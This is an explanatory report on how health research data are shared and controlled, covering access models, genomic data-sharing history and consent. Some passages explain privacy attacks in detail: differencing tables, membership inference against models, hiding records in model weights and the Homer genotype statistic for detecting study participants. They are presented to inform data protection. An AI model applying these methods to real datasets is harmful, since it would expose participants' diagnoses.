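In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) examined papers that use data from NHANES, an American health and nutrition survey whose data anyone can download. To produce a formulaic paper, an author picks one disease and one measurement, such as a vitamin level, runs a standard analysis, and reports any association. AI can write both the code and the text.

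Thompson and colleagues' warning about repeated tests on one dataset applies here. A survey with 100 such measurements and 20 diseases has 2,000 pairs to test. Even if no pair were truly related, about 100 would look statistically significant by chance, and each could become a paper. This can happen without any dishonesty. If each researcher tests a single pair and never hears about the pairs that showed no link, the false findings look as convincing as real ones.

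Some of the excess that Spick and colleagues found is probably good research. UK Biobank's platform doubled its active users in a year and has gained new kinds of data, so its output should have exceeded a forecast based on earlier years. Spick and colleagues also looked for formulaic titles and for shifts in where authors came from. These are better clues to poor research, but the Landsat researchers counted an influx of authors from new countries as a success. They had better evidence for this than volume, because the numbers of papers in leading journals and of papers with more than 100 citations also rose.

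Restricting access does not solve the problem by itself, since UK Biobank approves its users and is still on the list. The flood of weak papers also harms honest researchers, because publishers have begun to discourage submissions based on open health datasets. This most hurts researchers who cannot afford to collect their own data.

### What to count instead

A paper count gives the same weight to a chance association as to a discovery that changes treatment. Williams's count of diagnostic tests is more informative, because patients can use a test. Drug approvals are closer still to patient benefit. Berman and Burley report that the Protein Data Bank held structures for the targets of about 88% of the 171 new small-molecule drugs that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2018. This doesn't show that the drugs depended on the archive, since companies also determine structures themselves.

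Use in clinics is closer still to what patients care about, but it doesn't prove that a tool works well. An AI tool trained on UK Biobank data analyses heart scans in less than a second, and more than 1,700 sites in over 90 countries use it, according to Becaris Publishing. But hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when an independent evaluation found that it missed most cases. To prove its worth, a data holder would have to show that findings and tools based on its data work for patients from elsewhere and improve their care, and then compare this with what would have happened without the data.

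The last part is hard, but UK Biobank may soon provide an opportunity. As it reopens, some teams could regain access before others, much as some of Celera's genes became free a year before the rest. But the best-organised teams are likely to return first, because UK Biobank intends to review researchers' qualifications and their ability to manage data. That would make it unfair to compare early teams with later ones.

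A planned addition to UK Biobank's data looks like a more promising test. UK Biobank had intended to make family doctors' records from England available in late 2026, and expects them to roughly double the number of recorded cases of some conditions. Economists could then compare research on asthma or depression, which family doctors mostly treat, with research on conditions that hospital records already capture well. If the first group gained more new tests and treatments than the second, that would be much better evidence than an increase in the number of papers.

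## How do repositories decide who may use the data?

Vetting does not have to deter researchers, as the Landsat and DuPont cases showed, but holders of health data control access in different ways. Some let anyone download the files, some require proof of training and a signature, and some refer every request to a committee. Others keep the data on their own computers and release only results, or leave the data in the hospitals and send the analysis there. This choice affects how long researchers wait and how much participants are harmed when somebody breaks the rules.

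### The Five Safes

Many holders of health data have adopted the Five Safes, which split the decision about access into five parts. Staff at Britain's Office for National Statistics devised the approach in the early 2000s so that academics could study confidential surveys and business records. The data holder asks whether the project is a proper use of the data (safe projects), whether it can trust the researchers to follow the rules (safe people), whether the place where they work prevents misuse (safe settings), how easily someone could identify a participant from the data (safe data), and whether the results could reveal anything about an individual (safe outputs).

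Each of these controls is a matter of degree, and a holder can relax one if it tightens another. A hospital that cuts its records down to an age band and a diagnosis could reasonably give them to a student to use on a laptop. If it wants to share the doctors' notes as well, it needs to know more about the student or keep the notes on its own computers. The framework doesn't specify how much tightening one control makes up for relaxing another, so two careful holders can apply it to the same data and reach different answers.

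### Downloading the files

The MIT laboratory behind MIMIC also runs PhysioNet, a platform that hosts hundreds of medical databases. Merchant reports in *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* that people from more than 180 countries have registered on PhysioNet.

Some of PhysioNet's databases are open. Anyone can download the MIMIC-III waveforms, the signals that bedside monitors recorded in intensive care, without applying or signing anything. The licence also lets users pass the data on. *Shape and amplitude decoupling in pulsatile physiological signal synthesis and its evaluation* processed the waveforms for its own analysis and shared the new version on another website, Zenodo. Open data are supposed to spread like this, but PhysioNet could not recall the files if someone found a way to identify the patients. Because safe data are the only protection,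 open download suits data that would reveal little even to someone determined to misuse them.

PhysioNet requires applicants for MIMIC's patient records to take a course on research with human subjects, submit the training report, and state the general purpose of their work. Students must also name their supervisor as a reference. PhysioNet's staff check the applicant but not the merit of the project, which may help explain how paper mills have been able to use MIMIC.

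Users then sign a ten-point agreement with PhysioNet. They promise not to try to identify anyone, not to share their access, and to use the data only for lawful scientific research. They must report any passage that might identify a patient, and if they publish results, they must publish their code too. They can then download the whole database for free. The agreement has no end date and does not require users to delete their copies.

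Once a copy is on a user's computer, PhysioNet relies on the user to keep these promises, and AI services have made them easy to break by accident. A researcher who pastes a patient's notes into an online chatbot has sent them to a third party. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends running language models locally. PhysioNet interprets the agreement as banning any transfer of the data to outside services, but it also sets conditions for such transfers. The service must not store the data, train on them or let its staff read them. PhysioNet says it cannot verify what the services do.

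Enforcement is weak in other ways too. Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications*, doubt that temporarily suspending a user's access deters much misuse. They add that repositories often lack the staff and legal tools to monitor users. Neither of the two main federal rules, which cover health privacy and research participants, lets patients sue over a breach, though some states have begun to allow it.

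### Applying to a committee

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which holds genetic and health data from NIH-funded research. A data access committee decides on every request for dbGaP's controlled data. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* describes the steps. The applicant must be a permanent employee at about the level of a professor or senior researcher. Doctoral students and postdocs can work with the data but cannot apply. The applicant describes the planned research and names any collaborators and the institution's IT director. A signing official with legal authority to commit the institution then approves the request and sends it to the committee.

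The committee compares the plan with the limits attached to the dataset. If participants agreed only to research on diabetes, for example, the committee should reject a study of schizophrenia. It can also ask for more information if the work might stigmatise a group. Only federal employees sit on these committees, so no patient representative from outside the government can vote. Clayton and colleagues say this restriction has led some projects to reconsider where to put their data.

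According to NIH (2026), 1,123 investigators make about 4,430 requests a year. Each request takes the investigator an estimated 45 minutes and the signing official 30. Access is free and lasts one year, after which investigators must renew it or confirm that they have deleted the data. Users certify that they will not sell the data, pass them on or try to identify anyone. Since January 2025, they have also had to attest that they meet NIH's security standards. The system costs the government about $7.5 million a year, or about $1,700 per request, although part of that pays for adding new studies.

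After approval, dbGaP has much the same weakness as MIMIC, because users can download the data and the committee that reviewed their plan does not monitor their work. NIH asks users about security incidents in each annual report, but someone who had sold the data would be unlikely to mention it. NORC's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026), a report for the US health department, lists this reliance on users' honesty among the limits of controlled access.

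### Working on the holder's computers

Repositories can avoid sending out copies of their data by using a secure research environment. All of Us, the American research programme, approves researchers instead of projects. The researcher's institution signs an agreement with the programme, and the researcher proves their identity, completes training and signs a code of conduct. They can then start a study without waiting for a committee to approve it, but must post a public description of it. The data stay on a cloud platform, and researchers pay for computing beyond a free starting allowance. They may not take out individual records or publish any statistic that describes 1 to 20 people.

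OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse patient records without seeing them. Academics in Oxford and London built it in 2020 to study COVID-19 using the records of English family doctors. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that already store them. NHS England, which runs England's health service, approves each project. Researchers write their code using made-up records in the same format as the real ones. The platform then runs the finished code on the real records and produces summary results. It also publishes the code and a log of each run, so a researcher who tried to look up a neighbour would leave a public trace.

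Both systems make AI development harder. Clayton and colleagues warn that commercial cloud services can become extremely expensive for anyone who repeatedly refines a model. A developer who cannot open individual records will also struggle to find out why a model gets some of them wrong. And a locked platform protects participants only if its controls work. UK Biobank has such a platform, but its controls on downloads failed.

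### Checking what comes out

Researchers have to take results out of a secure research environment to publish them. An output check is an inspection of the results before they leave. At OpenSAFELY, trained staff examine each file, whereas All of Us relies more on researchers to apply its rule on small groups themselves.

For a table, the checker mainly counts the people behind each number. If a table shows that one patient under 20 at a clinic has HIV, anyone who knows the clinic's only patient under 20 has learned the diagnosis. Checkers therefore remove small counts. But people can sometimes recover a small count by subtracting one table from another. Suppose a researcher reports that 46 patients at a clinic took a drug and 12 of them had depression. A month later, a second table leaves out patients over 90 and shows 45 and 11. Neither table contains a small number, but together they show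 that the only patient over 90 who took the drug had depression. Rounding to the nearest five hides the difference, because both tables then show 45 and 10. It also makes the figures less accurate, which matters most for rare diseases.

Trained models are much harder to check than tables. A table may have 200 numbers, and the checker knows what each one means. A modest neural network has perhaps 10 million weights, and no checker can tell which patients influenced any of them. At four bytes each, the weights take up 40 megabytes, about ten times as much space as the laboratory results of 10,000 patients with 100 values each. A dishonest user could hide all of those results in the weights, and the file would look like any other model.

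Even an honest user's model can leak patient data. Some models store their training records. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, classifies a new patient by looking up the most similar old ones. Neural networks can also memorise training data, and Clayton and colleagues note that prompts have made GPT-2 and GPT-4 reproduce passages of theirs. They also describe membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, for example by checking whether the model is unusually confident about that record. If everyone in the training set was a patient at an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Membership inference can work even when the attacker sees only artificial records that the model has generated.

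A holder can run such an attack itself before it releases a model, though a model that passes the test may still be vulnerable to a cleverer attack. It can also require developers to add random noise during training, so that no single patient changes the model much. This method, called differential privacy, usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The most cautious choice is to keep the model on the platform and let outsiders send it cases, but a hospital would then depend on the platform for as long as it used the model.

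### Sending the analysis to the hospitals

In federated analysis, the data never leave the sites that collected them. To train a model this way, a coordinator sends the same starting model to each hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns the new weights, and the coordinator averages them, usually counting larger hospitals more heavily. For example, if hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patients return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one weight, the average weighted by patient numbers is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The coordinator sends the averaged model back, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

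DARWIN EU, the European Medicines Agency's network, uses a simpler version for statistics. Hospitals, registries and other holders keep their records in a shared format. When regulators want to know how many people take a drug, for example, a coordinating centre in Rotterdam writes the code, and each holder runs it and returns only summary results. Each holder can refuse to take part. Outside researchers cannot use the network for their own questions, so it does little to widen access to the data.

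Federated training works less well when the sites differ. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly people, their versions of the model will diverge, and the average may suit neither group. Clayton and colleagues list several remedies, including having sites share a small part of their data, though this partly defeats the purpose. The returned weights can also leak information, for the same reasons any other model can.

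A federated project may also need a separate approval for each site, and staff at each one to run the code. Testing can still depend on a central repository. *PP-GWAS* presents a private way to run genetic studies across several sites, but tests it on datasets of 13,060 and 22,683 people from dbGaP, which is a central repository.

| Access model | Who decides | What the user signs | What leaves | Cost to the user | Main weakness |
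|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open download (MIMIC-III waveforms) | Nobody | Nothing | All the data | None | Holder cannot recall the data or see who has them |
| Registration (MIMIC patient records) | PhysioNet staff | Data use agreement | A full copy | A training course | Holder cannot see what users do with their copies |
| Committee (dbGaP) | The user's institution, then federal employees | Data use agreement, with the institution | A copy, for a renewable year | About 75 minutes of staff time | Delay, and reliance on users to report misuse |
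| Secure research environment (All of Us, OpenSAFELY) | All of Us approves people; NHS England approves projects | Code of conduct and institutional agreement (All of Us) | Results | Computing (All of Us) | Costly for AI, and models are hard to check |
| Federated analysis (DARWIN EU) | The medicines agency and each site | Contracts between the sites and the coordinator | Summary results or model weights | Staff and computers at each site | Sites differ, and weights can leak |

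### One team, four datasets

Bridge2AI, an NIH programme, funded four new datasets for AI and let each project set its own terms of access. A university team that wanted to train one general medical model on all four would therefore face almost the full range of access terms.

The cell-map data describe laboratory cell lines that scientists established decades ago. The data are open on a University of Virginia website, and the team can get them the same day.

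The diabetes data, known as AI-READI, include eye scans, glucose readings and surveys. Everyone must register, prove their identity and accept a licence. People doing diabetes research can then download a watermarked copy, which should help the data holder trace a leak. But a general medical model is not diabetes research, so this team has to apply to a data access committee and sign a data use agreement. If its model only detected diabetic eye disease, it could skip the committee unless it wanted the more sensitive variables. The watermark is less useful when a team shares a model trained on the data, because the mark may not appear in the model's weights.

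The intensive-care data, known as CHoRUS, come from 14 health centres. The centres did not ask patients for consent, because the project is classed as minimal risk as long as the records are de-identified and kept under control. Nobody can download the records, because the project holds that unrestricted export would break federal privacy rules and state laws. Anyone using them must work on the project's Microsoft cloud platform.

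The voice data have the most layered terms, and these have changed. When Johnson, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues (2025) released an early version of *Bridge2AI-Voice* in January 2025, users had to register and sign PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement*, which allowed commercial research and required them to destroy the data when they had finished with them. The current version (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) covers 48,226 recordings from 1,370 adults. Users now need a signed agreement for the dataset and the same PhysioNet credentials as for MIMIC. A separate set of children's recordings is for non-commercial research only.

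Even credentialed users do not get the recordings. They get measurements such as pitch and loudness, and spectrograms, which are pictures of how the sound's frequencies change over time. The project dropped every second frame of the spectrograms to make speakers harder to recognise, and left out spectrograms of free speech. Details of medication and drug use are in a separate controlled-access release. A team that wants the original audio needs its institution's approval to apply to the project's access committee, and receives the files through Synapse, another data platform.

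Our team could download three of the datasets and train on its own computers, but it would have to bring the partly trained model into the CHoRUS platform to finish training. It would then have to ask permission to take out the weights, the kind of output that checkers are least able to judge. Downloads also have a drawback for participants. The current voice release leaves out 19 people who were in the previous one, some perhaps because they changed their consent, but anyone who kept the earlier files still has their data.

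### What the waiting buys

Access committees vary widely in how long they take to answer applicants. In NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*, a collection of older comments from users, one wrote that several committees answered in one to three working days, while the National Cancer Institute's had been taking two months, although its charter promised 21 working days. More recently, *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* tells readers who request its data to expect an answer within several weeks. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* finds that waits of many months are common where each data holder has its own review board, and cites Dutch research in which applicants could not predict how long they would wait. *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records* warns that a quoted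 "access time" often means the time to a committee's approval, after which researchers may still need ethics clearance or accreditation.

Committees cause only part of this delay. *From concept to approval* describes a Belgian team that wanted to link genetic data to a health survey. The team began in January 2023 and got its last formal approval in May 2024. The ethics committee answered the first application within about a month. The team then spent until December finding out what other data it could link and what the law required, and its second application took another three months. Clear information about which data exist and the terms for using them might have saved the team more time than a faster committee.

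Access can also be slow without a committee. MIMIC's instructions give several working days for approval, but in June 2026 PhysioNet warned applicants of significant delays because of staffing changes (*2026 News*, 2026). Committees are short of time too. In the survey reported in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, 71% of committee members said the work was not in their job description.

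The same survey found that 41% of committees require everyone to agree, 41% take a majority vote, and 15% leave the decision to the chair. The decision rule can matter more than the quality of the application. If each of three reviewers independently has an 80% chance of approving a request, a committee that needs all three votes will approve it 51% of the time, and one that needs two will approve it 90% of the time. Real reviewers talk to each other, which narrows the gap, but an applicant who needs data from both committees could still be approved by one and refused by the other.

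There is less evidence on refusals. NIH lists the most common reasons without saying how often they occur. Most of the listed reasons are paperwork errors that applicants can fix before resubmitting, such as an ethics letter that does not meet the requirements or an applicant naming themselves as signing official. NIH also lists research plans that do not fit the limits on the data, and refusing those requests directly protects participants.

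A refusal is more worrying when the data holder has a stake in the result. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* sought trial data from drug companies to repeat their analyses. Pfizer, which had bought the data from one trial, refused on the grounds that the request lacked scientific merit. The company may have been right, but nobody should have to judge the merit of a check on their own results. Having an independent committee decide would at least remove that conflict of interest.

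Committees are most useful where a person has to interpret a promise to participants or foresee harm to a group. They do little to prevent leaks once a user has the files, and secure research environments do much more. It therefore makes sense for a data holder to save its committee for difficult requests. AI-READI already lets diabetes researchers download the data without committee review and sends other uses to its committee. All of Us lets trained people start at once on a platform that limits what they can take away. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, told Merchant that when data are slow and hard to get, "the ideas that die first are the high-risk ones". This is one user's impression, but it fits the Landsat finding that easier access brought in newcomers who studied new places.

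Rules about who may apply can keep such newcomers out even when the committee is quick. NORC warns that smaller institutions may lack the resources or credentials for controlled data, and Clayton and colleagues make the same point about citizen scientists, who often have no institution to vouch for them. Tom Pollard was a doctoral student in London around 2009 when he found MIMIC online, after struggling to get usable data from nearby hospitals. MIMIC became central to his dissertation, and he is now PhysioNet's technical director, but he could not have applied for the data under rules like dbGaP's present ones.

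## How did genomics come to share data, and why did it add restrictions?

In the 1990s, the laboratories sequencing the human genome put their data on public websites, where anyone could download them, long before publishing any papers. Restrictions such as dbGaP's committees came later, once researchers had begun to store genetic data alongside people's diagnoses, and especially after 2008, when a group of geneticists showed that a study's published averages could reveal who had taken part.

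### Releasing data every day

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and eventually involved six countries. In 1992 its American funders, NIH and the Department of Energy, gave laboratories six months to deposit new maps and sequences in public databases. In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, brought about 50 scientists and administrators together in Bermuda, where they agreed to release data much faster. *Genomic data sharing* (2025) reproduces the text of the resulting Bermuda Principles, which called for laboratories to release assembled sequence as soon as possible and submit finished sequence immediately. Some centres would automatically release every stretch longer than 1,000 DNA letters each day, a practice that became known as the 24-hour rule.

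The idea of sharing genomic data came from biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) describes how John Sulston's laboratory in Cambridge and Robert Waterston's in St Louis mapped the worm's genome together. Each laboratory needed the other's latest data to catch errors and avoid repeating work, and by 1995 both were encouraging daily release of worm and human sequence. They then persuaded the much larger Human Genome Project to do the same.

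Human genes, unlike worm genes, were also worth a lot of money. When the scientists met in Bermuda, patents were pending on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes linked to breast cancer, and *Sorry you asked* reports that people at the meeting often brought up gene patents. An invention has to be new to be patented, so daily release meant that nobody could patent a public sequence just for having found it first. Maxson Jones and colleagues point out that companies could still patent genes with a known use, such as the one for insulin, and that the project's leaders did not oppose this.

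The scientists also had reason to worry that a patent holder would withhold data. Myriad Genetics had a monopoly on commercial BRCA testing in the United States, so it received almost all American samples and was best placed to find new variants. In 2004 it stopped sharing most of its data with public databases.

The Bermuda rule held because NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so other countries had to accept it to stay in the project. China could join in 1999 only by accepting it. Laboratories followed the rule less strictly than people now tend to remember. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that some centres never tried to release data daily, and that even Sulston's and Waterston's laboratories sometimes fell short, although *Sharing sensitive data in life sciences* describes release within 24 hours "without exception". Germany, France and Japan had policies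 that conflicted with the rule, and some governments gave their own companies limited early access to data. Maxson Jones and colleagues think this flexibility helped the rule survive, since a stricter version might have driven some countries out.

### A licence against patents

Scientists in several countries began the HapMap project in 2002 to chart the common differences between people's genomes. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to pass together from parent to child in blocks, or haplotypes. Researchers who know the blocks can test a few positions and infer many others, which makes it much cheaper to search for genes linked to a disease.

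Publishing the data did not remove the threat of patents. A company could combine the HapMap data with records of its own diabetic patients, find a haplotype that was more common in diabetics, and patent the link and stop other researchers from using that part of the map. Some people called this "parasitic patenting", according to NHGRI, the genome institute within NIH. The project therefore required users to click to accept a free licence before they could see individual genotypes, the DNA letters each participant had at the tested positions. Users promised not to block anyone else's use of the genotypes, and to share them only with people who had made the same promise.

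The licence had drawbacks. Nobody could copy the genotypes into a database open to people who had not signed it. It bound only those who had accepted it, and the project would have had to take violators to court. An article from inside NIH, *NIH data and resource sharing data release and intellectual property policies*, raises the opposite worry, that companies may not develop medical products if they cannot patent them. The HapMap project dropped the licence in December 2004, after it had produced the raw data, according to the Sanger Institute's *International HapMap Consortium Releases All Data to the Public* (2004). By then, publishing more of the map had left less for others to claim as new. The idea of attaching terms to free data survived, and GISAID, a database of virus genomes, also makes users accept conditions.

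### Who gets to publish first

Under rapid release, a team can spend years building a dataset, post it as it goes, and then see somebody else publish the main findings. Scientists get jobs and grants for their papers, so a team that expects this has good reason to hold its data back.

In 2003, funders, data producers and users met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, and divided responsibility for data sharing among the three groups. Funders would identify "community resource projects", which produce data mainly for others to use, and make free release a condition of their grants. Producers would release their data immediately and publish a description of the project at the start, including their planned analyses, so that users had something to cite. Users could do anything they liked with the data, but they were supposed to respect the producers' wish to publish the first major paper on it. There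 was no penalty for ignoring this, and producers were expected to tolerate occasional breaches to keep the data open.

Participants at a 2009 meeting in Toronto extended early release to other large biological datasets, such as protein data. They kept the same courtesy, under which producers announce their plans and other researchers let them do the first overall analysis.

NIH tried a firmer rule for its genetic studies. Outside researchers could get the data at once but could not publish anything based on them for 12 months. NIH dropped this rule in its 2014 policy because users found embargo dates hard to track, especially when one dataset had several, and might break the rule by accident. NIH (2014) instead let producers delay the release of processed human data for up to six months. The six months start only after the team has cleaned the data and begun to submit them, which typically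 takes about three months, so outsiders can wait about nine months for data that the Bermuda scientists would have wanted online almost at once. Some commenters on the draft wanted 12 or 18 months, while others complained that NIH was abandoning the Bermuda principles.

Data holders can enforce a delayed release more easily than a request that users let the data's producers publish first, because holders control the release date but not what users publish. However, a delay makes everyone wait, including researchers who never intended to compete with the producers.

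### How averages gave participants away

By then, NIH wanted to share data that were much more personal than a reference genome. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of markers, which are positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one DNA letter. If one version of a marker is clearly more common among people with the disease, a gene nearby may be involved.

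NIH published the frequency of each genetic variant in each group and required researchers to apply for individual records. This seemed safe because an average over 1,000 people appears to reveal little about any one of them.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to tell whether a person's DNA is in a sample left by many people. They were mainly interested in forensics, but the method also works on the allele frequencies from a genomic study, because these combine data from all the participants' DNA. It can therefore reveal whether a person took part in the study.

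For each marker, the method needs three numbers. *Y* is the person's own frequency for one version, which is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether they have no copies, one copy or two. *Pop* is the frequency in a comparable population, and *M* is the frequency in the study. The statistic is the person's distance from the population minus their distance from the study:

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

If the frequency is 0.30 in the population and 0.32 in the study, then for someone with two copies (Y = 1), D = |1 − 0.30| − |1 − 0.32| = 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02. The result is positive because the study's frequency is slightly closer to this person's value than the population's is. Someone with no copies would get −0.02.

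One marker proves nothing, because the study's frequency could easily be 0.32 by chance. Homer and colleagues therefore added up the results over many markers and compared the average with the variation expected from chance:

T = average of D ÷ (standard deviation of D ÷ √s)

Here *s* is the number of markers. For someone outside the study, the positive and negative results roughly cancel, and T is close to zero. A participant's own DNA has shifted every frequency slightly towards their genotype, so the positive results outweigh the negative ones.

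A rough calculation shows why the number of markers matters so much. Suppose a study has 1,000 participants, and the version we are counting has a population frequency of 0.30 at every marker. At each marker, a participant pulls the study's frequency towards their own by about 0.0003 on average, while chance moves it by about 0.01 in either direction, more than 30 times as much. Averaging over 50,000 independent markers shrinks the chance variation by the square root of 50,000, or about 224 times, to less than 0.00005. The participant's average effect is still 0.0003, about six times larger. This assumes that we know the population's frequencies exactly.

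Homer and colleagues got similar results from simulations based on the genotypes of 1,423 British people. About 50,000 markers were enough to detect someone who made up a thousandth of a mixture, and chips of the time could read ten times as many. The researchers then tested mixtures of real DNA from known people. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they identified everyone who was in it and nobody who wasn't, even where each person had contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, the method also flagged close relatives, so an attacker could look for someone using their mother's DNA.

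This attack has limits. The attacker needs a detailed genetic profile of the person from another source, with at least 10,000 markers according to NIH (2008). They also need a reference population of similar ancestry; otherwise, ancestry alone might make the person look closer to the study. The attacker learns only which group the person was in, but that can be enough to reveal a diagnosis, as with membership inference against AI models.

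### What NIH closed and then reopened

NIH removed the group frequencies from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper came out. Researchers could still get them, but had to apply as they did for individual records. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts and a large British consortium funded by the Wellcome Trust also withdrew their data.

NIH knew of no misuse of the frequencies and described their removal as preemptive in *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008). It also acknowledged that the same kind of data were still available in journals, on other websites and in conference talks.

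Ten years later it largely reversed the decision. Eric Green, the director of NHGRI, and a colleague announced in November 2018 that anyone could again see summary results from most NIH-funded studies. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, writes that NIH knew of no case in which someone had used these results to match a person to a study, except in research to show that it was possible. Access is still restricted for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated communities or stigmatised conditions. The institution that submits the data decides whether a study is sensitive, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018).

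The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody tried, because someone who secretly identified a neighbour in a schizophrenia study would be unlikely to report it. A better argument for the reversal is that summary results had kept appearing in papers and public databases throughout those ten years, so NIH's restriction gave participants very little protection while it inconvenienced researchers. However, the attack has become easier. In 2008 NIH was reassured because few people outside research had detailed genetic profiles. Millions have since bought consumer DNA tests, which read hundreds of thousands of markers, and some have posted their results on genealogy sites.

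Access to individual records remained controlled. Under its 2014 policy, NIH expected most projects with genomic data from at least 100 people to share the data and to ask participants for consent to future research and broad sharing. NIH expected this consent even for new samples without names, partly because better technology had made re-identification more likely.

A draft policy that NIH (2025) published in December would extend access controls beyond genomes to individual trial data, personal health data, head scans and protein data from the research it funds. Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk to be very low, or if a law or international agreement allowed it. Requiring users to register would not by itself count as controlling access. NIH is still considering whether to say that summary results should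 normally stay open.

The reasons for controlling access have also changed. In 2008 NIH worried that someone could identify a participant, while its new draft policy also responds to American laws and orders meant to keep bulk health data away from certain foreign governments. The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) accepts the need for security but warns against undue restrictions on collaboration. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, asked NIH to clarify what institutions would have to do (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy and Genomic Data Sharing*). Clear requirements matter because a small university would have fewer lawyers and security staff to apply the rules than a large one.

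### Standards that nobody has to adopt

Combining data from different places became harder as each country and funder wrote its own rules. In January 2013, funders and researchers met to discuss the problem, and within about a year more than 130 organisations in 40 countries had signed up to create the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health. *International ethics harmonization and the global alliance for genomics and health* (Knoppers, 2014) lists the alliance's aims as open technical standards, common guidelines on privacy and ethics, and encouraging people to share data and methods responsibly.

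Much of the Alliance's work is on technical details that cause trouble when laboratories handle them differently. Suppose a patient's DNA reads TAAG where most people have TAAAG. One of the three As is missing, but nobody can tell which, so three laboratories could record the same change at three different positions. A researcher searching for other patients with the change might then miss two of them. *The GA4GH Variation Representation Specification* sets out the Alliance's standard for describing variants so that computers recognise all three records as the same. Other standards help researchers find data, prove who they are, and run federated analyses.

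*GA4GH* (Rehm, Page and colleagues, 2021) explains how the Alliance keeps these standards practical. It worked with 24 large genomic projects, each of which was expected to commit the equivalent of at least two full-time staff and to try out the standards. Before the steering committee approves a standard, it is reviewed by experts who did not help write it. Like the groups that develop internet standards, the Alliance relies on people adopting its work because it is useful.

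The Alliance cannot make a hospital share data, override a country's privacy law or punish a researcher who breaks an agreement. Its ethical framework is guidance too, although it draws on human rights law. Rehm and colleagues, who include many of the Alliance's leaders, concede that outsiders can rarely access data from individual health systems. A standard makes it easier for willing hospitals to combine their data, but does little to get others to share.

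Some geneticists now think voluntary arrangements are not enough. After the 2026 leak from UK Biobank, *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) called for enforceable international frameworks to replace sharing based on trust in approved institutions. Governments would have to create these frameworks because the Alliance has no enforcement powers.

### Would the same rules work for hospitals?

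The Bermuda scientists had several advantages that hospitals lack. Most importantly, two funders paid for nearly all the work and could refuse to pay laboratories that withheld their data. Governments, insurers and patients pay hospitals for treatment, not for data. A government that funds most of a country's care could require its hospitals to contribute, but not hospitals in other countries. A research funder can impose conditions only on the data it pays for.

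The laboratories also needed each other's data because they were building one genome together, and the worm biologists had already learned over years that sharing saved everyone work. A hospital can treat its patients well without seeing another hospital's records, and it may regard the other hospital as a competitor. Sharing can still help it, for example when doctors diagnosing a rare disease need to find a similar patient elsewhere. That may be why genetic diagnosis is a more promising place to build habits of sharing than billing records or routine scans.

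The last advantage was that early openness put few people at risk. The laboratories assembled the reference genome from the DNA of a small number of anonymous volunteers and published it without medical histories. Genomics added most of its restrictions when it began to link DNA to disease. Hospital records contain diagnoses from the start, and far less information than 50,000 markers can be enough to recognise someone in them. In the earlier example, it took only an age, a district and a rare disease.

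The Bermuda approach of daily public release therefore does not suit hospital records, but a funder or government can still require hospitals to deposit data promptly and then control who uses them. NIH's 2014 policy similarly required data sharing and left decisions on access to a committee.

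## Do patients have to agree?

The law often doesn't require patients to agree. An American hospital that strips names from its records can usually pass them to researchers without asking the patients, and British data protection law allows research on records without patients' consent. People who volunteer for a study, though, nearly always sign a consent form. Data holders differ in how much they ask people to agree to, how often they ask, and what they do when someone doesn't answer.

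### From one study to no question at all

Specific consent is agreement to one named study. Its advocates argue that people can only weigh the risks of something they know about, and that someone may be glad to help diabetes research but object to a study of inherited mental illness. But a repository would have to ask every participant about every project. For UK Biobank, with half a million participants and 5,000 projects, that would have meant 2.5 billion requests. Many people would have stopped answering, and those who carried on would not have been typical.

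Broad consent is agreement to a range of future research under stated governance. UK Biobank's volunteers gave it when they joined between 2006 and 2010, when nobody could have described the AI models that researchers now train on their data. The best argument for broad consent is that it makes this uncertainty explicit. Participants agree without knowing the details of each project, in return for a promise that the data holder will refuse unsuitable ones, so the consent is only as good as the holder's judgement. Broad consent also produces a sample of volunteers. Only about one in 18 of the people UK Biobank invited took part, and they were healthier and better off than the average Briton of their age.

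Some holders use dynamic consent, renewing consent over time, often through a website where participants can see new projects and change their choices. This lets someone who was happy with university research in 2008 refuse commercial AI in 2026. It also favours people with time and an internet connection, and Clayton and colleagues note that giving individuals continuing control over access can be difficult. The holder must still decide whether to keep using the data of participants who never log in, which amounts to an opt-out, or to stop and lose those participants.

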